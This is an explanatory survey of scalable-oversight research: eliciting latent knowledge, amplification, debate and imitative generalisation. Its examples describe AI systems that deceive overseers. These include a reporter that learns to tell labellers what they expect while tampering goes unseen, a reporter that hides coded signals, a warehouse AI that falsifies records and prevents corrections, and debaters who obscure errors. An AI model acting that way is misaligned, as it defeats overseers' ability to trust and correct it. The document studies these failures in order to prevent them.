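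The training method also seems to matter. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easier problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Christiano describes. Reinforcement learning transferred best. But when models were trained on a procedure in one form and tested on it in another, transfer was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage training sequence improved it. A developer who can only label questions of one form may therefore have more trouble getting a model to generalize to other forms than to harder questions.

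### A theory of elicitation

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) give a mathematical version of the selection argument. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. In earlier experiments the stronger model often did better than its supervisor, and Awano and Suzuki want to explain how pretraining could make that possible.

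They represent each prompt and response as a list of d numbers, x, and assume that the correct reward is a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = Σₖ rₖ*(θₖ · x)

Here θₖ is a direction, so the reward for task k depends on a single weighted sum of the numbers in x. To learn a task, the strong model has to find that task's direction. Pretraining has already given it a smaller space of s dimensions that contains the direction. The model also has a separate group of neurons for each task.

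The strong model generates examples, nearly all from the target task's space. The weak model, a small network specialised in that task, scores each one. The training rule caps the score, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it and uses the result to adjust the strong model's neurons.

Awano and Suzuki prove that after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a substantial share of the target task's neurons point in almost exactly the right direction. The total number of dimensions, d, affects the number of steps only through those logarithmic factors, because pretraining has already narrowed the search. They also prove that the training preserves the directions for other tasks, provided those tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can make the model lose tasks whose directions resemble the target's.

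In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, target neurons that started close enough to the right direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps. With ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps. By then, many neurons for the other task had drifted towards the target's direction.

The theorem assumes that the labels are already good. The weak model's neurons must point almost along the correct direction, and its average error, relative to the task's weight in the reward, can be at most on the order of 1/√s, or about 0.09 in the simulation. These errors limit the guarantee for the strong model's alignment. Awano and Suzuki say that the strong model surpasses the weak one in the sense that it learns the target task while keeping other abilities that the weak model never had. They do not show that it answers target-task questions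 correctly where its supervisor is wrong, which the naive strategy requires.

The proof also requires the target reward to be an even function, which gives the same value for θ · x and −θ · x. This rules out a direction with true statements at one end and false ones at the other, because a reward for truth must score the two ends differently. Awano and Suzuki also do not analyse how the model learns to turn its directions into final scores. They use two-layer networks and idealised data, and leave transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

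Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak-to-strong training can succeed when pretraining starts the strong model close enough to a good solution. They build on earlier proofs that learning fails when training starts from random parameters. In their analysis, the strong model improves at first, then stops improving at a level set by the weak supervisor's bias.

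## The case that labels teach a model to predict its labellers

Less biased labels would raise the limit that Yao and colleagues describe, but Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that training could fail even with perfect labels. A model could answer every training question correctly and still give false answers later, because it had learned to predict what its labellers would say.

### The guarded diamond

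Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's locks, doors and other machinery, which are too complicated for the owner to run herself. She can watch the room through a camera.

The AI uses a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A reward model trained on people's ratings scores the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose video would score highly. Usually those actions stop thieves. But a video also looks good if somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. A powerful search may find plans that lead to either outcome, and the raters would see nothing wrong.

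The predictor needs information about the tampering to predict the video correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows it in place, a predictor that didn't represent the screen would predict an empty pedestal. So the developer adds a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter is truthful, raters can reject any plan for which it answers "no", even if they don't understand how the theft worked.

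Under the naive strategy from the previous section, the developer lets a weak AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious, and trains the reporter on people's answers about what happened. Later, the reporter has to answer questions about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The labeller might have one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country".

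A direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and converts them into the labeller's terms. A human simulator ignores all the predictor's variables except the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
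| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and the reporters give the same answers on them. Their losses are therefore equal, so training on the labels doesn't favour either one. If training produces the simulator, the AI's search will again favour tampering whenever it would fool a person.

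### Giving whatever answer scores best

Christiano described a more general version of the problem in 2020. In his example, a model M predicts only things people can check, such as what Alice will say, and M* is M plus the "last mile" that puts her thoughts into words. To get M*, a developer could reward correct answers to checkable questions and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. M would fail this test because it doesn't describe anyone's thoughts.

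The instrumental policy would pass. If L(x, y) is the loss that training assigns to answer y on question x, this policy outputs

y(x) = the answer y for which M predicts the lowest L(x, y)

When asked whether Alice is happy, the instrumental policy predicts which answer the questioner will find most believable. People can observe the loss, so M can already predict it. The policy only needs a way to replace one question with another, which may take much less new machinery than the last mile.

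If M is weak, the instrumental policy will do badly because M won't know enough about people or its own training. Christiano expected this problem to disappear by the time M reached roughly human level. Testing M on facts that people can check would not reveal the policy, because it gives true answers wherever they score best. When the best-scoring answer in training is the labeller's own answer, this policy is called the human simulator.

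So far this shows only that the wrong policy is possible. Christiano thought training might favour it because labels contain errors and because a capable model may already contain a good predictor of people.

### Errors that a model can predict

Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no labels for whether a room contains a chair, and 50 are predictably wrong because the labellers always overlook chairs hidden behind a table. If the model can infer from other evidence that those chairs are there, a direct translator matches 950 labels, while a reporter that predicts the labellers matches all 1,000.

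The difference in loss is large. If the translator can't tell which labels will be wrong, the best it can do is put 95% confidence in each of its answers, for a total loss of

1,000 × (−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 286 bits

The labeller-predictor can give every label a probability close to 1, so its loss is close to zero. If training chooses the reporter with the smallest sum of loss and description length, it will choose the translator only if the translator's description is more than 286 bits shorter than the labeller-predictor's. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, it would have to be more than 28,600 bits shorter.

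However, a reporter doesn't need a complete model of the labellers to match all the labels. It could translate directly except for chairs behind tables, where it would copy the labellers' mistake, and report everything else correctly. As the labellers' errors become more varied, a general model of them has more of an advantage over this approach, because each new kind of error would need another exception.

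Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside for most of their report. They thought there were many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and that even perfect labels might produce the simulator.

### Reusing a model of people

Christiano argued that a fine-tuned model could predict its labellers by reusing what it had already learned about people. It would only have to locate the part of its world model that represents what goes into the training set. To report honestly, it would need rules connecting its internal concepts to the many meanings of ordinary language. In a 2021 illustration, he supposed that the honest rules would take 10,000 bits to describe and that predicting the labeller would take 1,000. If training favours short descriptions, it would then favour predicting the labeller even if the labels contained no errors.

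*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that came out of work with Christiano, questions whether the gap is so large. A world model that includes people must contain much of what their words mean, and an honest reporter might reuse that too. The post calls it very plausible that this removes the labeller-predictor's whole advantage. But if the model represents people as collections of neurons, word meanings may be hard to extract. If it represents how people use language, including their mistakes, a reporter that reuses that part will copy the mistakes as well.

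Current language models learn about people from what people wrote, so they seem unlikely to represent people only as neurons. They could easily have learned people's mistakes as well as their vocabulary.

Preventing reuse might not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator could be simpler than a direct translator even if it had to model people from scratch. Most of their counterexamples rely on that possibility.

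### Penalising the simulator

The 2021 report treats the search for a remedy as a game. One player proposes a training strategy, and the other describes a conceivable predictor for which it would fail. A single clear failure is enough to reject the strategy. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened the game to outsiders and offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions and $274,000 in awards. A proposal could win by surviving every counterexample the Center had listed. The Center then published new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

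Many of the proposals add a penalty that should fall more heavily on the simulator. A penalty on complexity might do this, because a simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor. The penalty could fail if the translator is more complex than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to three rules. In their version, the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only rough counts of live cells and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, but the simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave.

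Suppose, using invented numbers, that those rules take 10,000 bits and people recognise 20 kinds of object. If each object is a pattern of 100 cells, the translator needs at most 2,000 bits for the patterns, and the penalty favours it. If each is a pattern of a million cells that nobody can describe more briefly, the translator needs 20 million bits. The rules might grow too, but Christiano and colleagues expect them to grow more slowly than the patterns, so the penalty would eventually favour the simulator.

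Christiano also looked for a way to offset the complexity of honest answers. He proposed training one model with two outputs, an honest answer and a prediction of the human's answer, and requiring them to agree on carefully chosen questions. Most of the ways a model could represent human speech would break this requirement, so imposing it reduces the information needed to specify the right one. In his illustration, the honest output takes 10,000 bits to specify and the requirement reduces the total by the same amount, which removes honesty's disadvantage without giving it an advantage.

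*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes several ways to defeat the proposal. For example, one modified version requires agreement only on questions the human should be able to understand. A model can easily satisfy this by representing a human who understands nothing, so the requirement no longer saves enough to make up for adding the honest output. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to that version.

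A penalty on computation is more promising. A simulator must reason through the human's model of the world to answer even one question, while a translator may be able to look the answer up, because the predictor has already done most of the computation. The penalty can fail if the predictor has, say, 10 trillion variables and a lookup involves so many of them that simulating a person takes less computation. But Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than their others. If the training questions required difficult inferences from the video, the simulator might need far more computation than the translator. They could not rule out a clever dataset that achieves this, and left the question for further research.

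A developer could also penalise a reporter for relying on what the predictor computes late, such as the finished video, which the simulator needs. Suppose a thief rigs the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has represented the rigged camera, a reporter can tell what people will believe, although it can't yet tell whether the theft will happen. If the reporter stops there to avoid the penalty, it will answer that the diamond is safe.

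### Rewarding answers that reflect what the predictor knows

The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, even if the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other. A developer could therefore reward answers that change with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center answered that a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reflecting whether the diamond is safe.

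More sophisticated entries rewarded the reporter only if its answers helped a second AI, for example by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Entrants limited the possible answers and checked them for consistency to make such codes harder to use. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could still vary some details, especially where tampering is possible. It admitted that this reply requires an additional pessimistic assumption, that an efficient code of this kind exists.

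Consistency checks across many cases could also expose a simulator. In an example from the 2021 report, the vault's computer performs an innocent-looking operation that leads to camera tampering 49% of the time. The vault also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. A direct translator treats tampering and a successful defence as independent, and reports them together in about 0.5% of cases. A simulator answers from the videos, about half of which show the diamond, without accounting for what the operation does. It attributes half of those videos to tampering and half to a successful defence, so it reports each in about 25% of cases. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases, but the simulator reports them together in only 0.5%.

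A developer could penalise this odd pattern. Christiano and colleagues sketch a reporter that avoids the penalty by adjusting its answers until the correlations look right. They argue that, even with this extra work, the reporter would need less computation than an honest one, but they say the argument is far from conclusive.

### Improving the labels

A developer could collect labels that the simulator would get wrong, rather than penalising it. In one proposal from the 2021 report, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result herself. Suppose people could find 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong, while one that checks all 100 flaws gets it right. But the second reporter will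 still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants might teach people that physics, as the next section describes. Christiano and colleagues think this could fall short even if the assistants are completely honest. Ordinary training might produce a network that predicts how proteins fold with a fraction of the compute needed for one that can also explain why. With the same compute, the assisted labellers would understand less than the model. Training could then produce a simulator of the assisted labellers, which would fail on whatever they had not learned.

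Some prize entrants proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly well-informed labellers, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might instead learn to predict the judgements of a labeller slightly better than the best one in the data.

Correcting mistakes after they come to light has a similar weakness. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined an AI that runs a warehouse and tampers with its performance records. Its developers discover the tampering and add it to the training data as a failure. The corrected data fit two lessons, so the AI might learn to concentrate on running the warehouse well, or it might learn that if it ever tampers with the records, it must make sure nobody can add such a correction again.

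Finally, labellers could judge answers only when they are sure. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving an answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and 0 otherwise. An AI critic can point out how a labeller may be mistaken, so that she withholds doubtful labels. If the labellers in the chair example withheld 45 of their 50 wrong labels and kept the 950 right ones, the translator's disadvantage would fall from 286 bits to about 45 bits.

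Confident mistakes in the labels would still give the labeller-predictor a lower loss than the truthful reporter. Avoiding all such mistakes in a billion labels would require an error rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest learning from fewer labels, or finding the few that most influence the reporter and checking them again. If this removed every harmful error, the two reporters would have equal losses again, and the developer would still need some reason for training to produce the truthful one.

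### What a worst-case argument leaves open

Every counterexample describes a predictor invented to defeat a proposal. In most of them, simulating a person is easier than translating directly. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen with real networks, since much of their internal computation already looks complicated, but they do not claim that training usually ends this way. They find it plausible at first sight that the naive strategy would work. They still want a method that works in the worst case, because they fear that one which works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning.

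So the argument shows only that training on labels isn't guaranteed to avoid the simulator. It doesn't estimate how often real training would produce the simulator, which a developer would need to know before relying on labels. It also doesn't prove that the problem is insoluble. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

Optimists can also reply that simulating a person takes more computation than reporting a fact. Christiano made much the same point in 2020 about the instrumental policy, which first computes what is true and then computes what to say. If honest answers scored best, giving them directly would take less computation. But networks also learn by finding simple descriptions, and he thought that selecting for low computation instead of simplicity would make models less competitive. The reply is therefore strongest where the model's concepts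 are close to the labeller's and translating between them is both simple to describe and fast to compute.

Another hope is that weak models start out honest and stay honest as they improve. A model that understands little about people is bad at simulating them, so direct translation may be the easiest way for it to answer. If its abilities grow gradually, updating the translator might always take a smaller change than switching to a simulator. The Alignment Research Center described this as a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers.

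Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world. For example, a model that had tracked whole objects in the Game of Life might begin to track cells as well. The new method might at first affect predictions only slightly, but the reporter would need a completely new translation to use it. Adding a simulator for the new method could be easier than learning that translation, and the reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge. The counterexample depends on the new method arriving without any internal link to the old one. If the predictor already converted between cells and objects internally, that conversion would give an honest reporter much of what it needs.

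A developer also doesn't have to rely on a single reporter. Christiano and colleagues would, if they had to handle the problem with existing methods, train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. That would work as long as at least one reporter detected each problem and nothing in training rewarded false alarms.

### The Center's programme since the prize

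In December 2021 the researchers hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress or see clearly why the problem is hard. Christiano gave a 25% chance that progress in that time would change their whole picture. They were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A translator's answers are consistent because they reflect structure inside the predictor, whereas a simulator makes its answers consistent by searching for a story that fits the video.

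In late 2022 the Center developed this idea into a programme on detecting anomalies, which aims to explain why a model behaves as it does on ordinary inputs and then flag any input on which it behaves the same way for a different reason. In the vault example, this would flag a video that shows the diamond because of a thief's screen, without anyone having to train a reporter to describe the screen. After Christiano left in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, the Center continued with the mathematics needed for such explanations, including ways to estimate how often a small network will produce a very rare output. The Center does not claim that this work solves the problem posed in 2021.

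## The case for helping labellers with amplification and debate

Since training may produce a reporter that simulates the labeller, a developer can try to improve the labeller's answers. A person with help from capable models can answer questions that she couldn't answer alone. If her assisted answers drew on everything the model knows, a reporter that copied them would tell the truth even about a stolen diamond that a fake video shows still in place. Amplification and debate are the best-known proposals for giving her that much help. Both repeatedly reduce hard questions to small ones that a person can judge, which gives her more help than a critic's comments on a finished answer would.

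### Amplification

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed amplification as a training method in 2018. In outline, it works like this:

1. A person answers questions that take her, say, ten minutes each, and developers train a model on her answers.
2. She moves on to harder questions. She splits each one into smaller questions, passes those to the model and combines its replies.
3. Developers train a new model to give her combined answers directly.
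4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new model as her assistant.

Suppose she asks her assistant ten questions each time. With her first assistant, an answer reflects 11 ten-minute steps, her own and the ten that the model imitates. With the next it reflects 111, and with the fifth 111,111, or about nine years of full-time work. She still spends only ten minutes on each label. These figures hold only if every model copies the previous round perfectly and the questions can be split in this way. The idealised limit is a person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. Researchers call this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

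### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes a single step, a call to a code library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to check which version the system runs.

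If every claim in an argument rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, it has a million claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path through them, and an honest critic can steer it towards a false one. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a speaker describes the hope that every answer people rely on leads back to something a human fully understood.

With perfect debaters this works remarkably well in theory. Let v be the judge's rule for deciding whether a debate about question x supports answer y. The model defending y can always win if

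∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = yes

That is, it has an opening argument c₁ such that, whatever the reply c₂, it has a further argument c₃, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take an extremely long time.

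### Ascription universality

Christiano asked in 2019 whether such methods can match any reasoning a model might do, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond what teams of people can understand. His *Towards formalizing universality* defines the property these methods would need, ascription universality. A question-answering system, such as a person judging a debate, has this property if it is at least as well informed as any simpler computation it oversees.

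We find out what A believes by asking it. C may be a network that can't answer questions, so Christiano counts any belief that a reasonable method would ascribe to it. For example, if a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, we can say it believes the number is prime. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition.

A doesn't have to be closer to the truth on every question, since even a better-informed person is sometimes unlucky. Write E_A[X] and E_C[X] for the two systems' estimates of a quantity X, and E for the expectations of an outside observer. A dominates C if

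E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. Suppose the observer learns that A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 20%. If A dominates C, the observer expects rain with 70% probability. C's estimate makes no difference, because A has already taken account of whatever C knows.

This would close the gap between labeller and model. If the predictor's internal state implied that a thief had put up a screen, the assisted labeller would know about the screen too. A simulator of the assisted labeller would then give the same answers as the direct translator, so it would matter much less which one training produced. The guarantee is only that we would have no reason to expect the model to know something the labeller doesn't, so it depends on the observer's judgement. Christiano thought that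 was enough, since the reason to worry about AI safety is that we expect something bad to happen.

He wanted A to need only slightly more resources than C and allowed it to use C as an aid. For example, the debaters could share a network's weights and activations throughout its training. But he did not think any of the practical versions he listed, including this one, was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

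### Knowledge that rests on a whole dataset

Christiano's easiest case is a model that answers questions by making short deductions from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". People using amplification could follow the deductions, see that the axioms predict the data well and conclude that they are probably true. If the model simulates a room atom by atom, people also need a hypothesis that connects the atoms to Alice and Bob. Christiano worried most about methods that predict well for no reason anyone could follow. The only evidence for such a method is its record of accurate predictions, and the labeller has to work out from that record what else the method implies about the world.

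The Klingon model is in this position. Suppose one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". Christiano pointed out in 2020 that this disagreement doesn't split into simpler ones. The debaters could cite phrases that contain the word, but each phrase is weak evidence, and to interpret it they would have to agree on what the rest of it means, which may be just as hard. They might not even be able to cite the phrases, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list all the documents that taught her what a word means.

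Suppose the model saw 10,000 phrases containing "qapla" in pretraining, and each phrase is as weak a clue as one document in the business-plan example. If 5,200 independent phrases favour "minor success" and 4,800 favour "great success", the surplus of 400 makes "minor success" almost certain. But if each debater quotes twenty phrases that favour its side, the judge is left at even odds.

According to Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, debate alone could answer every question of this kind only if it included sub-debates the size of the whole training set at arbitrary points in the argument. She considered this a ridiculous amount of computation. Without these sub-debates, developers could refuse to trust the model's answer or just hope it was right.

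For much the same reason, Christiano concluded in 2020 that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a scalable solution on its own. He expected that amplification would eventually miss some of the model's knowledge, because no sequence of assisted human steps would produce that knowledge, and a model trained on those steps would never learn to report it. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, since it addresses other gaps between people and models, such as speed and experience.

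### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also has trouble with arguments that can be split into parts. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report on tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this problem obfuscated arguments. They had no solution to the problem and thought it might limit amplification too.

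For example, a quick test can show that a number N is composite without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater can claim that such an N is prime, divide the possible factors into ten intervals and assert that each interval contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false but not which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen interval into ten more. If only one interval contains a factor each time, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right six times in a row.

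The judge can't fix this by siding with whoever says there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### What the theorems assume about an honest debater

The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one can factor N. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. Its honest debater needs only polynomially many steps in the size of the problem, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many, but the debaters have to write out a complete argument that humans can check. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, that argument can be far too long for the AI to produce even when the version an AI could check is short. The honest debater in this theorem therefore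 needs a human-checkable argument that it can write out, and such an argument seems to be missing for "qapla".

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to splitting in 2025, with rules that don't require anyone to find the error. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues from that subclaim until it reaches a final one, which a human judges. When the prover gets the direction of an error right, it earns a reward proportional to the error's size.

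Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error the same way in the next round, the estimate will be off by 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about these rules. Against any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average payoff close to what its correct answers earn. This holds even if nobody can answer the subclaims. An honest prover, on the other hand, wins reliably only under two conditions:

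- It can correctly answer the original question and every subquestion in its argument.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed limit.

A model that has learned what "qapla" means but can't justify it in steps fails the first condition. The estimator can give low probabilities to the subclaims in the model's argument, and the correct translation then loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, because the rules can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. Developers would notice the failure, since the prover's average payoff would fall below a known threshold, but what the model learned would still not reach the labels.

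The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof constructs it using the correct answers, so training would have to find it some other way. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a guarantee for each question, with rules under which honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. The prover states which subclaims are true. Its opponent can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or pick a subclaim to dispute. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and the prover says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, the prover must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers.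 A paper picked at random from the two-thirds is then a false one with probability

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it and the opponent would have to check all 50, so the prover loses under the rules. The prime-number argument would also lose if the limit on sensitivity were below ten, because it fails if any one of its ten intervals contains a factor.

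An argument with three levels, and 99 subclaims under each claim, has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the opponent has a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim at each level, it catches a lie in at least one in 64 debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

This changes what the "qapla" example shows. If the prover claims that 5,200 of the 10,000 phrases favour "minor success" when in fact most don't, at least 200 of the 5,200 are misreported, or one in 26. A hundred random challenges would catch at least one of these about 98% of the time. So debate can cope with weak evidence spread over many documents if the limit on sensitivity is loose enough, the prover knows how each piece counts, and a person can judge any piece she is shown. A judge who doesn't speak Klingon wouldn't meet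 the last condition.

### When the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept

All these theorems concern debaters who already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, can seem to solve problems that are intractable in general. They think this is because it has learned something about the proteins that nature produces.

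In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's rule from verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. In some cases they construct, the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge is wrong k times. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is around 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. On a problem of comparable difficulty, an ordinary learner that sees the labels themselves would make about 142 by the same rough count. These are worst cases, but they matter because a few bad verdicts could do more harm in debate than the same number of bad labels does in ordinary training.

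Lechner and colleagues also found cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn, while cooperating ones learn after a constant number of mistakes. Similarly, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that if the judge is weak and the advisers are reasonably calibrated, letting them resolve their disagreements gives more accurate verdicts than making them compete. Debate forces the advisers to disagree on every question, and a judge with no ability of her own has to pick between them at random. But developers want debate for models they can't yet trust, so calibration is a strong assumption.

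### Experiments in which the debaters hold a passage

Most early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In the usual design, as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes it, both debaters read a passage from a reading-comprehension test and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge reads only the debate. In a well-known version from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters support their arguments with verified quotations. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

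This shows that a judge can get information out of models that compete to persuade her. But in these experiments she lacks only a few thousand words of text, and the debaters can often settle the question by quoting a sentence or two that she can understand. What a model absorbs in pretraining is spread over trillions of tokens that it can't look up, so a debater drawing on it may have a well-founded hunch but no sentence to quote.

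### Experiments without a hidden passage

Results are less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. In a separate test with model judges, a consultant arguing for the right answer raised accuracy more than a debate did, but one arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced it. A developer who doesn't know whether the consultant is arguing for the right answer would do better with debate.

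*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on code and logic problems that a program could mark. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate made no difference in two pairings of models, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked answers far less often after seeing a critique, by tens of percentage points. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so one independent critique delivered most of the benefit. That helps developers who want to spend less on oversight, but it suggests that these experiments barely tested the repeated narrowing of a dispute, which is supposed to let debate work on harder questions.

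*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has the design closest to the problem of pretrained knowledge. It reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with model judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. The debaters had no privileged access to the answers, so any advantage had to come from what they had learned. Debate improved people's judgements, but results for model judges were mixed. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). With over 40 experiments, about two would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so neither result is strong evidence on its own. The improvement among people is more encouraging, but scientists have already explained known discoveries in writing, and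 a debater can repeat those explanations to the judge.

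## The case for giving people what the data taught the model

A judge who doesn't speak Klingon can't tell what "qapla" means, because the evidence is in thousands of phrases that she hasn't read and couldn't interpret. In 2020 Christiano proposed a way to give her that evidence in condensed form. Developers would search for background material that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. People would then use the material to answer new questions, and a model would learn from their answers. Christiano called this "learning the prior". Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

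### How the scheme works

Suppose developers have a large dataset D of questions x with known answers y, and they want answers to a different set of questions, D′. For example, D might hold forecasts from past years, and D′ questions about the years ahead. Developers would usually fit a network to D and run it on D′. But many functions fit D equally well and disagree on D′, and the network's design and training method determine which one the developers get. A person who had studied D would choose among these functions by her own sense of what is plausible, and she might choose a quite different one.

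If D is small, she can read all of it and answer the new questions herself. Imitative generalisation is meant for cases where D has, say, billions of examples and she has time for a few pages. The developers look for background material, Z, that condenses what D has to teach her:

1. People read candidate versions of Z and judge how plausible each one is. Developers train a model, Prior(Z), to predict these judgements.
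2. People assume that a version of Z is true and judge how likely answer y is for question x. Developers train another model, f(y|x,Z), to predict these judgements.
3. A search looks for Z*, the version of Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x,Z)

where the sum covers every example in D. As the search reaches new kinds of Z, people judge samples of those as well, and developers retrain both models.

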